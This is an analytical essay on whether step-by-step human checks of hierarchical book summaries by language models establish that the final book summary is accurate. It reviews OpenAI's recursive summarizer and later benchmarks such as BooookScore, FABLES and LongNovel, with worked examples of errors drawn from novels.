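The best evidence that step-level comparisons can push training in the right direction is that the 175-billion-parameter models trained on them got significantly better whole-book ratings than the ones trained only by imitation. The improvement was smaller for the 6-billion-parameter models. Apart from the leak at the first leaves, the people making these comparisons saw only one node's inputs.

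The models with reinforcement learning had also trained on many more labels, though, which might account for some of their lead. Wu and colleagues checked this on the first leaves with the smaller model:

- Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 demonstrations.
- Training on 10,000 of each clearly beat imitating 20,000 demonstrations, and comparisons took about a third as long to collect.

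So past a certain point, collecting comparisons helps more than collecting extra demonstrations, at least on leaf tasks. Nobody ran the same check on whole books, where each data point takes far more work to collect.

More strikingly, a model trained only on the first subtree did about as well on whole books as the models trained on the full tree. The first subtree covers 10 to 13 passages, or about 6,000 to 7,800 tokens, which is roughly 5% or 6% of a typical novel. Training on it never included a second merge, a root summary, or any text past the opening.

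Automatic measures gave similar results. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the large first-subtree model scored 43.2 for word overlap with the references, against 41.5 for the full-tree model. The full-tree model scored slightly higher for similarity in meaning, at 0.182 to 0.178. In another test, a separate model answered questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries, and its answers were marginally better with the first-subtree summaries.

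This works because the task is much the same at every node: write a shorter version of the given text. What the model learned on openings carried over to endings and to summaries of summaries. But a model that has learned this skill can still summarize a particular book badly. The premise is about whether the checks on one particular tree establish that its root is good, and the first-subtree result supports that only indirectly.

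Wu and colleagues report that the temperatures that worked best on leaves were also best on whole books, but the evidence for this is weak. For the small imitation-trained model, 0.6 was best on both. For the large one, about 0.3 was best on leaves, while all three temperatures did about equally well on whole books. The claim therefore rests on one clear match among three candidates, which would happen by chance a third of the time. There is a similar hint at the first merges, which were generally rated better after more training on leaves, although the team didn't study this carefully.

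Node ratings also worked once as an early warning. The last large full-tree model the team trained was noticeably worse on whole books than the one before it. Labelers' ratings of single nodes had already shown this "convincingly" before anyone rated a book summary, and the model was worse at every level of the tree. A drop at every level is the easiest kind to catch, but a supervisor who looked only at node ratings would have correctly rejected the model without reading any of the books.

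### Where more node judgments did not help

If training on the first subtree, which covers the opening of each book, was enough, then the labels from the rest of the tree, including those on the merges that produce the book summary, added nothing that readers of whole books could detect. Wu and colleagues found the full-tree models "disappointing" and offer several explanations without settling on one. They had done little tuning of the large models because of the cost.

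The best large full-tree model was better than the best first-subtree model at higher-level tasks and worse at lower-level ones, and the two did about equally well on whole books. Higher ratings for nodes near the root did not mean a better final summary, presumably because the root was now summarizing worse material. The team suspected that their sampling was the cause, since only about a third of the tasks in this phase of training were leaves, whereas leaves make up 200 of the 224 summaries in a typical tree. Averaging ratings by level would have shown a different trend from averaging them by node, and neither average guarantees a good summary of the book.

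It is still unclear why the later model did worse on whole books. Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or bad luck in a training run. They first suspected the imitation-trained model or the reward model, which stood in for the human judge when the summarizer was trained. But on lower-level tasks, neither had become much worse at predicting what labelers wrote or chose. They add that this project's reward model never worked as well on leaves as the earlier one had on Reddit posts, and that they should have started with shorter passages.

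The labelers compared summaries and, when a node's input consisted of other summaries, also rated how coherent that input was. They agreed with each other less about which output was better when they found the input less coherent, though Wu and colleagues don't report the size of this effect. They also say that input quality gets worse higher up the tree. The least reliable labels are therefore near the top, where a single judgment covers a large part of the book.

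Some of this may come from the books themselves, since a novel with a tangled plot could produce both muddled summaries and honest disagreement about them. Either way, the data show the problem only where labelers disagree. Two labelers who read the same clear but false input will agree with each other, and their agreement will count as a sign of quality.

Even at a leaf, where the input is a passage from the novel itself, a person working alone misses flaws. Saunders and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the book summarizer, asked labelers to find flaws in summaries of passages that were mostly under 2,048 tokens. Labelers who could consult model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of the additional flaws were nitpicks, but the study also included summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading, each with a known flaw, and labelers with critiques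 found those flaws 50% more often. Labelers without critiques missed some of these flaws even though they had the passage in front of them and could read it in a few minutes.

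## Two books: a misread passage and a missing subject

The labelers who missed planted flaws in short summaries had the right passage in front of them. Wu and colleagues describe a mistake that, by their account, could not be caught from the passage alone. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character, Elizabeth Bennet, for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the text of that leaf doesn't, and the model wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

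### A dance that became a proposal

Wu and colleagues don't identify the passage, and the novel has several candidates. In chapter 17, Mr. Collins hopes for "the hands of all my fair cousins in the course of the evening" and asks Elizabeth for the first two dances. At a ball in chapter 18, Mr. Darcy surprises her with "his application for her hand", and "without knowing what she did, she accepted him". She turns down a similar request from Darcy in chapter 6.

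In all three places, dancing comes up within a few lines. A leaf holds about 450 words, so it would normally include the mention of dancing unless the book was split just there. Wu and colleagues had the actual leaf and say its text leaves the meaning open. If they are wrong, this was an ordinary misreading, and a leaf evaluator could have caught it.

Their account covers only the leaf summary. They don't say whether a labeler ever judged it or whether the proposal appeared in the summary of the whole book. The following illustration uses Darcy's request at the ball and supposes that the cut removed every mention of dancing.

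The leaf summary might be "Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand in marriage, and she accepts." Most evaluators would pass it, since asking for someone's hand usually means proposing. A strict one would object that the passage never mentions marriage, and the model could revise the summary to "Darcy asks for Elizabeth's hand, and she accepts." The passage supports every word of that, but the next node up receives only this sentence, without Austen's text. It will probably read the sentence as a proposal too, with less evidence against that reading.

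The evaluator at the first merge sees a dozen leaf summaries, one of which reports an engagement. The others may fit badly with it, since Elizabeth and Darcy argue while they dance and Collins proposes to her the next day as if she were free. The evaluator could well notice the conflict but has no way to find out which summary is wrong, and OpenAI told its labelers to treat the inputs as true. A merge that includes the engagement therefore passes, while leaving it out would lose marks because an engagement is the biggest event in the group.

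A false engagement, like an invented murder, is far more likely than most leaf errors to reach the root, whereas a request for a dance would have disappeared at the first merge.

Further up the tree, the false engagement conflicts with real events, because Darcy does propose in chapter 34 and Elizabeth refuses him. If a node receives "she accepts Darcy" and then "she refuses Darcy", a reasonable summary might be that she broke off the engagement. The node's evaluator would find that well supported, but a reader of the book would reject it at once because there was no engagement to break.

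That reader might also pass a summary built on the same bad leaf. Elizabeth accepts Darcy's second proposal in chapter 58, so if the merges reduce the affair to "Darcy proposes, and Elizabeth eventually accepts", the root is accurate. Neither a failed node nor a full set of passes is enough to show whether the book summary is right.

Training on the novel apparently didn't prevent the model's mistake. OpenAI says the public-domain books it chose as samples were part of GPT-3's training data, and a novel as widely copied as Austen's almost certainly was too. Wu and colleagues credit Kelly Clancy, who isn't among the labelers they thank, with finding the mistake.

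This kind of problem may be common. Wu and colleagues list the problems labelers reported in the book summaries, roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters comes first. The model attributed actions to the wrong characters, got relationships wrong and sometimes named a minor character, or even the author, as the protagonist. The narrator's name is often missing from a first-person passage, so the model has to get it from earlier summaries.

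The summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* that scored 2 overall looks like a case of this. The narrator is Finn, a girl who dies in a crash and watches over her family afterwards. The model's summary never mentions her. In the summary, Mo, Finn's best friend, who survives in the novel, dies in the crash and then notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. The story makes sense again if Finn's name replaces Mo's in both places. Wu and colleagues don't print the summaries below this one, so we don't know at which level the names were swapped. If it happened in an early leaf, previous context could have carried the error into later ones.

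### When a later chapter changes an earlier one

Previous context could have helped with the dance, because Chapter 17 announces the ball and a summary of that chapter might have shown the model and the evaluator what kind of evening it was. But a node receives nothing from later in the book, so previous context can't help when the explanation comes after the passage.

Wu and colleagues give the example of mysteries. A detail such as the foundling's birthmark looks trivial in chapter 2, so the evaluator of that leaf summary is right to penalize including it. When the detail turns out to matter in chapter 30, the model's previous context consists of summaries that left it out. Even a context window large enough to hold every earlier summary would not recover it.

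Many detective stories offer a second chance to record a clue, because the detective repeats the clues when explaining the solution. The leaf summary of that scene can include both the clue and its meaning, and an evaluator can check both against the passage. If a novel leaves readers to make the connection, there is no such scene to summarize.

Hidden identities cause another problem. Labelers reported that the model occasionally chose a quotation that misrepresented a character, for example when that character was pretending to be someone else. The evaluator finds the same words in the passage and approves the quotation, but anyone who has finished the book knows that the character was pretending.

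When a book jumps around in time, a reader can understand each passage without knowing where it belongs in the story. Labelers named Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom* as an example. Its narrator, Gifty, moves back and forth through her life. The best human-written summary mentions one brother, Nana, who becomes addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of an overdose. The model's summary first says that "her brother Buzz" died of a heroin overdose three months after the parents came to America. In the next paragraph, it says that Nana injures himself playing basketball, gets hooked on OxyContin and dies of a heroin overdose in a parking lot.

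These are almost certainly the same death. A passage where Gifty remembers losing her brother and one that narrates the loss could each have an acceptable leaf summary. Someone then has to notice that both summaries describe one event, which is hard to suspect when they give different names and dates. A person who had read the novel rated the full summary 4 out of 7 for accuracy.

The labelers listed six problems, with scene switches and flashbacks fifth and the misleading quotations last. If that order is right, later chapters that change the meaning of earlier ones did less damage than confusion about who did what or missing the point of the book, which was second on the list.

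### A presidential memoir without the presidency

Labelers found that the model often collected unimportant, disconnected details and that many summaries missed the "essence" of the story. In Wu and colleagues' example, a summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's 2020 memoir of his political rise and first years in office, never mentioned his presidency. They don't print the summary or say which of their models wrote it.

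Other summaries of the book did mention the presidency. The best-rated one from the large model trained with reinforcement learning begins with Obama winning in 2008 and goes on to health care reform, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The best-rated one from the large imitation-trained model opens by saying that Obama is writing about his experiences as president, then uses some of its limited space on a woman called Laura, who has breast cancer. These were the best of six and the best of nine, so they don't show how often summaries left out the presidency, but they do show that dividing the book into passages didn't make the omission inevitable.

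A summary can lose its subject when every passage takes that subject for granted. A 450-word passage about the oil spill might cover engineers arguing over how to cap the well, and a good leaf summary would report the argument and its outcome. It could leave out that Obama is president, which is true throughout the passage but isn't something that happens in it. The labelers' guidelines also encourage the omission, since each summary was supposed to flow from the previous context, and a text that continues smoothly doesn't keep reintroducing its narrator. The evaluator would also have trouble noticing, because anyone who reads "Obama approves the raid" will fill in that he is president without thinking.

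This can't be the full explanation for *A Promised Land*, though, because the memoir also describes the election, and any decent summary of that passage would say that Obama won. For the root summary to omit this, some merge must have dropped it. An evaluator checking that merge would see "Obama wins the presidency" in the input and nothing like it in the output, and should catch the omission. So the case is weaker evidence against checking every step than it first seems, unless the fact was lost gradually. "Wins the presidency" could become "wins the election" at one merge and "after a successful campaign" at the next, with each change small enough to pass.

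The model's tendency to favor earlier material, also on the list, may have contributed. Obama's memoir starts long before the White House, and a summary that spent most of its length on his youth and early career could run out of room for later events. At each merge, the evaluator might take off a point for a slight tilt toward the beginning, and after three merges the summary would barely cover the end of the book.

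Wu and colleagues' other example, love or resentment that builds up through small details, is a bigger problem for the step-by-step argument because no passage contains the missing fact. As with the invented couple who grow apart, there is no single event to record, like the election night, and no merge where a node judge could see the theme in the input summaries but not in the output.

How serious this problem is depends partly on the author. Elizabeth's feelings for Darcy change slowly over much of *Pride and Prejudice*, through a letter, a visit to his house and a series of small kindnesses. But in chapter 44 Austen has her lie awake for two hours trying to work out what she feels, and the narrator explains her feelings at length. A leaf summary that covers that page can state the theme outright, and evaluators can check that the higher-level summaries keep it. If an author leaves readers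 to notice such a theme for themselves, the tree will miss it.

Wu and colleagues think a model that learned where to divide a book, instead of using fixed cuts, might avoid some problems like the misread dance, because a passage that included the start of the ball would have settled the question. They doubt this would recover the scattered theme. A summarizer could keep one small hint of resentment in every leaf summary for a merge to combine, but labelers penalized minor details, and the model's summaries already tended to report specific events when they should have described a character's state of mind.

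### What models keep when they read everything at once

Both failures seem to be reasons to let one model read the whole book. GPT-3 couldn't do that, but models released since 2024 can, and two studies from 2025 measured what these models' summaries of long texts retain.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested single-pass summaries in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, using a benchmark they call HAMLET. It contains 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens, cut into stretches of 4,000 tokens. For each stretch, GPT-4o listed a central theme, the supporting points under it and the specific facts under those, which produced more than 22,000 key facts in total. GPT-4o then wrote 814 questions, each about one stretch. Each tested model received the entire novel and a question, and answered with a short summary.

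Deng and colleagues call the three levels root, branch and leaf, but these are levels of detail within one stretch of text and have nothing to do with a summary tree. Recall is the share of the listed facts that appear in the answer. Half the questions were analytical, about deeper meaning, and half were about the course of events. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recall fell steeply as the facts became more specific:

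| Level of detail | Recall, analytical questions | Recall, narrative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Theme of the stretch | 0.764 to 0.902 | 0.774 to 0.952 |
| Supporting points | 0.432 to 0.540 | 0.426 to 0.640 |
| Specific facts | 0.113 to 0.265 | 0.153 to 0.383 |

Recall also dropped for material between 20% and 80% of the way through a novel, and for specific facts it was up to 0.10 lower there than at the beginning or end. Larger models had higher recall overall but were no less prone to this drop. Longer answers didn't have noticeably higher recall.

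The high scores in the top row don't mean a model that reads a whole novel will keep its subject in the summary. Each question specified which part of the story to look for, and each theme belonged to a stretch of about 3,000 words. Deng and colleagues made their list of facts by dividing the book, so a resentment that builds up over 100,000 tokens wouldn't be on it. The benchmark therefore measures something close to what happened to the mystery's clue, which is one small fact in a long book, but it doesn't test for an omission like the missing presidency.

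Deng and colleagues' check on the grading is more encouraging for judging in parts. When GPT-4o judged whether sentences were accurate by looking only at the relevant 4,000 tokens, it agreed with three expert graders 91.6% of the time. A GPT-4o method that used the full novel agreed 52.9% of the time, little better than a coin toss. But each question came from that same stretch of text, which is about the most favorable setup for a judge that sees only part of the book. A true statement about another chapter would have no support there. On narrative questions, only 27% of sentences that matched none of the listed facts were judged accurate. Deng and colleagues take the rest to be inventions, but some may have been true of another part of the book.

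The second study, *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025), covers accuracy. It also looks mainly at single-pass summaries, with one test of merging. It used news stories, scientific articles and sets of documents, but no books. Average input length ranged from about 800 to 88,000 words across datasets, and most inputs had five documents or sections. An automatic checker scored each summary sentence against every document and credited the sentence to the document that supported it best.

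On four of the six datasets, summaries were least accurate about the documents in the middle. Reordering the documents had mixed effects. On one set of scientific articles, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% in the original order to 62.1% with the most important documents in the middle. On a dataset with 100 documents per summary, the worst place for the important documents was first, where accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 84.6% when they were last. On medical papers, putting them in the middle gave the best score, 93.4%, compared with 91.3% for the original order.

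Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o build small summary trees, summarizing each document and then merging the summaries two at a time or all at once. Both versions were less accurate than a single pass on every dataset they tested. They hadn't tuned the prompts much, and nobody checked the intermediate summaries. The inputs were also short enough for GPT-4o to read easily in one pass, whereas Xu and colleagues found that dividing the work improved summaries at 128,000 tokens. These models are at least two years old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

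The checker was unreliable. Its verdicts matched human annotations with a balanced accuracy of 63.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o did about as well when it read all the documents together (64.1%) as when it judged them one at a time and kept the highest score (63.3%). Wan and colleagues recommend judging one document at a time because changing the order of the documents moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 7.8 points when it read them together. Under the recommended method, a sentence passes if any single document supports it, so in a novel "the colonel drowns" would pass even though he later returns.

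## BooookScore and FABLES: judging without the book and with it

BooookScore (2023) and FABLES (2024) also used whole books and human judges. They are easier to compare than most studies because some researchers worked on both and FABLES reused BooookScore's prompts and code. The main difference is that BooookScore's judges had only the finished summary, while FABLES's judges had read the book.

### Marking confusion without the book

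In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarize 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens. Like OpenAI's team, they used recent books to limit memorization. GPT-4 summarized each book in two ways. One was hierarchical merging, with leaves of 4,096 tokens. The other was *incremental updating*, in which the model revises a single running summary after each passage and compresses it whenever it gets too long.

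Four proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books without seeing the books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" This took about half an hour per summary. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones, or 1,193 altogether, which the researchers sorted into eight types:

| Type of error | What the proofreader notices | Merging, per 100 sentences | Updating, per 100 sentences |
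|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without needed context | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or barely explained | 1.21 | 2.75 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
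| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the summary contradict each other | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | Grammar or wording is wrong or ambiguous | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The three kinds of omission make up 57% of the errors in merged summaries and 65% in updated ones. Merging did better on every error type except inconsistency, where the two methods were almost level. Merging's advantage is a little surprising, because a model updating a running summary has information about what came before, while a leaf late in the book may be summarized with little or none. Chang and colleagues think updating does worse because its instructions are more complicated, requiring the model to choose what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize.

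The proofreaders checked passages that others had highlighted as errors and agreed that 79.7% were confusing. Nobody measured how many confusing passages they had all missed, so the true error rates could be higher.

The team then automated the process by having GPT-4 check each sentence of a summary for the eight types of error. The score, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences with none of these errors. Proofreaders agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's marks, about as often as they agreed with each other's.

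### Checking claims against a book already read

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided the long reading time of OpenAI's project by hiring 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. They listed 26 books, averaging 121,000 tokens, and five models summarized each book in February 2024.

GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 short, standalone claims. A reader labeled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partially supported or impossible to verify, then explained the choice and quoted the book where possible. Readers then commented on each summary as a whole. A reader who had already read the book took about 11 hours to work through five summaries of it.

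| Model | Longest input per leaf, in tokens | Faithful | Partially supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

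The Claude 3 Opus row covers 24 books. It also provides little evidence about merging, because Opus and GPT-4 Turbo could often read the whole book, or most of it, in one pass. GPT-4 had to merge about 60 leaf summaries two at a time, in six rounds, and still did as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

For two of the books, a second reader labeled 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3% of them. The disagreement rate is about as large as the share of Opus's claims that weren't labeled faithful, so Opus's exact score isn't very reliable. The gap between Opus and Mixtral is too large for disagreement between readers to explain.

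Most claims were correct, but very few summaries were correct throughout. Kim and colleagues report in one place that four of the 130 summaries contained only faithful claims, and in another that five did. Two of the four came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and none from Opus. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors had been spread evenly at random, about one in 2,400 summaries of 23 claims would have had no errors, but two of its 26 had none. Errors therefore cluster in particular summaries, and in the worst one two thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

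Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims. Of these, 38.6% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 31.5% got an event wrong. Claims about causes and high-level claims about the narrative made up 11.2% each, and claims about what a character thinks or feels made up 7.5%. In one summary of Rebecca Ross's novel *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt's father pressures him to join the family business. According to the reader, the father actually bribes people so that Roman can have his dream job.

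The book directly contradicted 36.8% of the claims. For 50.2%, the reader had to reason indirectly from the evidence, often combining several pieces of it. An evaluator with only one passage could still catch some of the errors in this second group. For example, one claim was that a man called Dean stirs up tension with a palace server. The reader objected that the encounter only shows another character being protective, which someone with just that scene could also have pointed out. Other claims can only be checked against the whole book, such as one that a largely linear novel was non-linear and full of flashbacks.

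Coverage was the most common subject of the readers' general comments. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of Opus's summaries and 84.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, with the other models in between. Kim and colleagues sorted the omissions into events, characters, details, relationships and themes. Key events were omitted most often, from between a third and two thirds of summaries depending on the model. Significant details were missing from 17% to 39%, and GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out a crucial character in 23%. These figures depend on what readers thought to mention in a free-form comment, so they are more likely too low than too high.

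At least 20% of Opus's summaries also overemphasized the ending at the expense of the beginning, whereas OpenAI's 2021 model tended to favor earlier material.

### Can a summary that reads well be wrong?

Both teams report omissions as a leading problem, but they use the word differently. In BooookScore, the summary mentions a mysterious man without saying who he is, so the proofreader can see that something is missing. In FABLES, the summary may leave out a character entirely, and a proofreader reading only the summary wouldn't notice, just as nobody could tell from a smooth summary of Obama's youth that his presidency was missing.

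False claims can be just as hard to spot. In one FABLES summary of R.F. Kuang's *Yellowface*, Patricia Liu, the mother of a dead novelist, discovers that June has sold the daughter's manuscript and confronts her. The claim is clear and makes sense as part of a plot, but a reader who knew the book pointed out that Patricia never confronts June.

Three models took part in both studies with the same prompts and leaves of 2,048 tokens:

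| Model | Sentences with no coherence error (Chang and colleagues) | Claims labeled faithful (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2% | 71.5% |
| Mixtral | 81.5% | 68.7% |

The two columns cover different books, and one counts sentences while the other counts claims, so the percentages can't be subtracted from each other. The models come out in the same order in both, which is some reason to think that coherence can help in choosing between models. It's a poor guide to whether a particular summary is true. Claude 2 had the highest coherence score of any model when merging, 91.1%, but Chang and colleagues found that its summary of Janika Oza's *A History of Burning* named the wrong woman as a character's mother.

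A proofreader can occasionally catch a factual error without the book, when the summary contradicts itself. In one summary, a man called Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, and the proofreader asked how that could be if Cynthia is their mother. At least one of those relationships is presumably wrong, but a reader would need the novel to tell which. Without the book, a proofreader can also raise false alarms. A stranger may be mysterious because the author wanted him to be, and a sudden jump in time may follow the novel exactly.

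The FABLES readers were in a bad position to judge coherence because they worked from GPT-4's list of claims, in which names had replaced pronouns and each claim was written to make sense alone. If a summary had left it unclear who "he" was, GPT-4 would have had to pick someone before any reader saw the claim. A summary could do well in FABLES and still be hard to follow, so a supervisor who cares about accuracy, coverage and coherence would need both kinds of check.

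### The summaries nobody judged

Many root summaries in these results fail when judged as summaries of the whole book. This doesn't show that the premise is false, because neither study had anyone judge the leaves or the merges. A false claim in a Mixtral summary might have been invented in one leaf, where an evaluator with the passage could have caught it.

The best hint of another kind of failure comes from the pages after the end of the story. Kim and colleagues fed in each book complete with its acknowledgments and author biography, and the last leaf sometimes contained little else. This extra material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries by the models other than Opus. One summary included whom the author thanks at the end of the book. That is accurate and covers what matters in an acknowledgments page, so the leaf summary could deserve to pass its check. At the next merge, the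 model receives a plot and a list of thanks and has to decide whether the thanks belong in the story. The evaluator checking that merge ought to question them, but might reasonably take them for a short final chapter.

Some summaries even contained whole storylines invented from a single mention. One presented the digital age as a theme of a story that isn't set in the modern world, apparently because the author's social media accounts were listed at the end. Without the intermediate summaries, we can't tell whether this was invented in the leaf summary or in a merge. Opus, by contrast, twice refused to merge a summary of the story with one dominated by back matter because the two didn't fit together, so it has scores for only 24 books.

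Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's hallucinations. They too scored only finished summaries, using automatic measures. Wu and colleagues collected ratings of nodes and of whole books, but not both kinds of rating for the same root.

Of these studies, *RAPTOR* comes closest to checking both levels of the same trees. The team sampled 150 nodes from trees built on 40 stories, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the summarizer, and checked them by hand. Six of the 150, or 4%, contained something invented. At that rate, a tree of 224 nodes would have about nine such nodes. The finding that inventions didn't spread upward is encouraging, but it rests on only six cases. Even if 39% of inventions spread, a sample of six would show no spread about one time in 20. The team also didn't compare the top summaries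 with the full stories, so these trees can't show whether a root can be bad when all its nodes are sound.

Researchers could test this directly with the 247 claims that FABLES readers labeled unfaithful. They could trace each one down its summary tree and have someone who hasn't read the book judge every node on the path. If every node passed, the claim would be a counterexample to the premise as it applies to accuracy. If any node failed, step-by-step checking would have worked for that claim.

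### Newer models and automatic checkers

The FABLES percentages describe models from February 2024, and updating them means finding more people who have read the books being summarized. Kim and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the readers' job on seven of the books, with 654 faithful claims and 69 unfaithful ones. They scored the checkers by F1, which has a maximum of 100% and combines the share of unfaithful claims a checker finds with how often it is right when it calls a claim unfaithful.

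| What the checker had | Checker | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the claim | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.7% |
| Five short passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.9% |
| The passages the human reader quoted | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.9% |
| The entire book | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% |
| The entire book | Claude 3 Opus | 58.2% |

Opus also scored 95.5% on the faithful claims, but that means little, because a checker that called every claim faithful would have scored 95.0%.

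The third row is the most relevant to judging in parts. The checker did badly even with quotations that the human readers had picked as evidence. The quotations often left out names, and a claim about a novel's theme can only be checked adequately against the whole novel. The automatic judge used by Deng and colleagues did well with part of a novel, but the question already determined which part it needed.

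Their own accuracy figures, published in August 2025, are much lower than those in FABLES. Given an entire novel, GPT-4o got about 64% of its sentences right on analytical questions and 61% on narrative ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 53% and 55%. That judge could reject true statements about other parts of the novel, so the lower figures aren't evidence that models have become less accurate since Claude 3 Opus.

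*LongNovel* (2026) tests more recent models on checking summaries rather than writing them. Researchers at East China Normal University, the video company iQIYI and Tencent assembled 600 summaries of texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and half of the summaries had factual errors. Some errors were in summaries written by models, and the researchers had models insert the others into summaries written by people. A checker had to decide whether each summary contained errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 83% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, or 75% when told to reason step by step. Only 100 summaries were of texts that long, so the margin of error is about eight or nine points either way.

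These scores suggest that automatic checkers can't yet replace the FABLES readers, since even the best of the three gave the wrong verdict on about one long text in six. The scores don't measure how faithfully the models of 2026 summarize a whole book.

The team also tried checking in parts. They cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters, checked each piece against the most relevant part of the novel, and rejected the summary if any piece failed. With texts of 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 83% but lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's from 68% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. *LongNovel* attributes the drop to the larger number of decisions that smaller pieces require, which lets a weaker checker's mistakes accumulate. An English summary of 1,200 words would have nearly 100 pieces, and a checker that wrongly rejected one sound piece in 100 would reject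 most error-free summaries.

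## From verdicts on sentences to a verdict on the summary

Evaluators give each node one verdict that covers several sentences. At full length, a leaf summary in OpenAI's tree has about 96 words and a root summary about 290. An evaluator who passes a summary because most of its sentences are right lets an error into the tree, however carefully the others check. So the question of whether checking the parts amounts to checking the whole also applies within each node, where it is easier to study because the texts are short enough for people to check each sentence and the whole summary.

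### Minimum and mean

Researchers usually define a summary as unfaithful if it contains even one unsupported sentence. But many of their datasets have only one yes-or-no label per summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) ask whether the people who gave those labels followed that rule.

Suppose a summary has three sentences and the source supports only two of them. If a supported sentence counts as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, the weakest-link rule gives the summary the minimum, 0, and it fails. The mean is 0.67, so an evaluator who goes by overall impression might well pass it.

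To find out which rule people follow, the team had five language models label every sentence. They were open-weight models (anyone can download them) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The team then took the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels and calculated how closely each correlated with the human label. If people are strict and the model never errs, the minimum matches the human label every time, for a correlation of 1. The mean does slightly worse. For summaries of *M* sentences, each with probability *p* of being supported, its squared correlation with a strict label is:

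$$\rho^2 = \frac{M p^{M-1}}{1 + p + \dots + p^{M-1}}$$

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, the correlation is about 0.95. If the mean does at least as well as the minimum, that suggests people are averaging.

The test only works if the models are accurate enough, because one false alarm drops the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of a three-sentence summary by only a third. In the same example, suppose people are perfectly strict and the model mislabels 5% of sentences. The minimum still scores higher than the mean, 0.75 to 0.74. At 10%, the mean scores higher, 0.592 to 0.586, even though people are still judging strictly. The team therefore calculated a maximum error rate for each benchmark and checked the models against its own labels for 100 summaries.

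### Four benchmarks, two clear patterns

The benchmarks cover news summaries (AggreFact-CNN and HaluEval), short answers and claims from mixed sources (AggreFact-Other), and longer summaries of scientific papers, government reports, meetings and news (DiverSumm).

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Models for which the mean matched better | Summaries labeled faithful in which all five models flagged the same sentence or different ones | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
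|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The correlations were modest, from 0.07 to 0.47. With the largest model, the mean had a higher correlation than the minimum on HaluEval (0.47 against 0.39), but the two were nearly equal on DiverSumm (0.41 against 0.40), whose summaries are the closest in length to a book summary. A small gap doesn't prove that people were strict, because in a simulation based on DiverSumm the gap was zero even when 40% of the labels came from averaging.

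The two unanimous results are weaker than they look. Nobody judged the HaluEval summaries as wholes. HaluEval treated existing reference summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write false counterparts, so a mismatch there reflects the quality of the references more than how people judge. On AggreFact-Other, more than half the sentences in the accuracy check were fragments or too unclear to label, which left 28 sentences for estimating the models' error rates.

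Those error rates matter because the maximum was 32.2% on AggreFact-Other and 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN. Zhang and colleagues say that every model's 95% confidence interval stayed below the maximum, but in their appendix all five intervals extend past it on AggreFact-CNN, and three do on AggreFact-Other. The other two benchmarks avoid this problem because strict labels would favor the minimum there at any error rate below 50%. No benchmark therefore has agreement among all five models, error rates clearly below the maximum, and labels that people gave to whole summaries.

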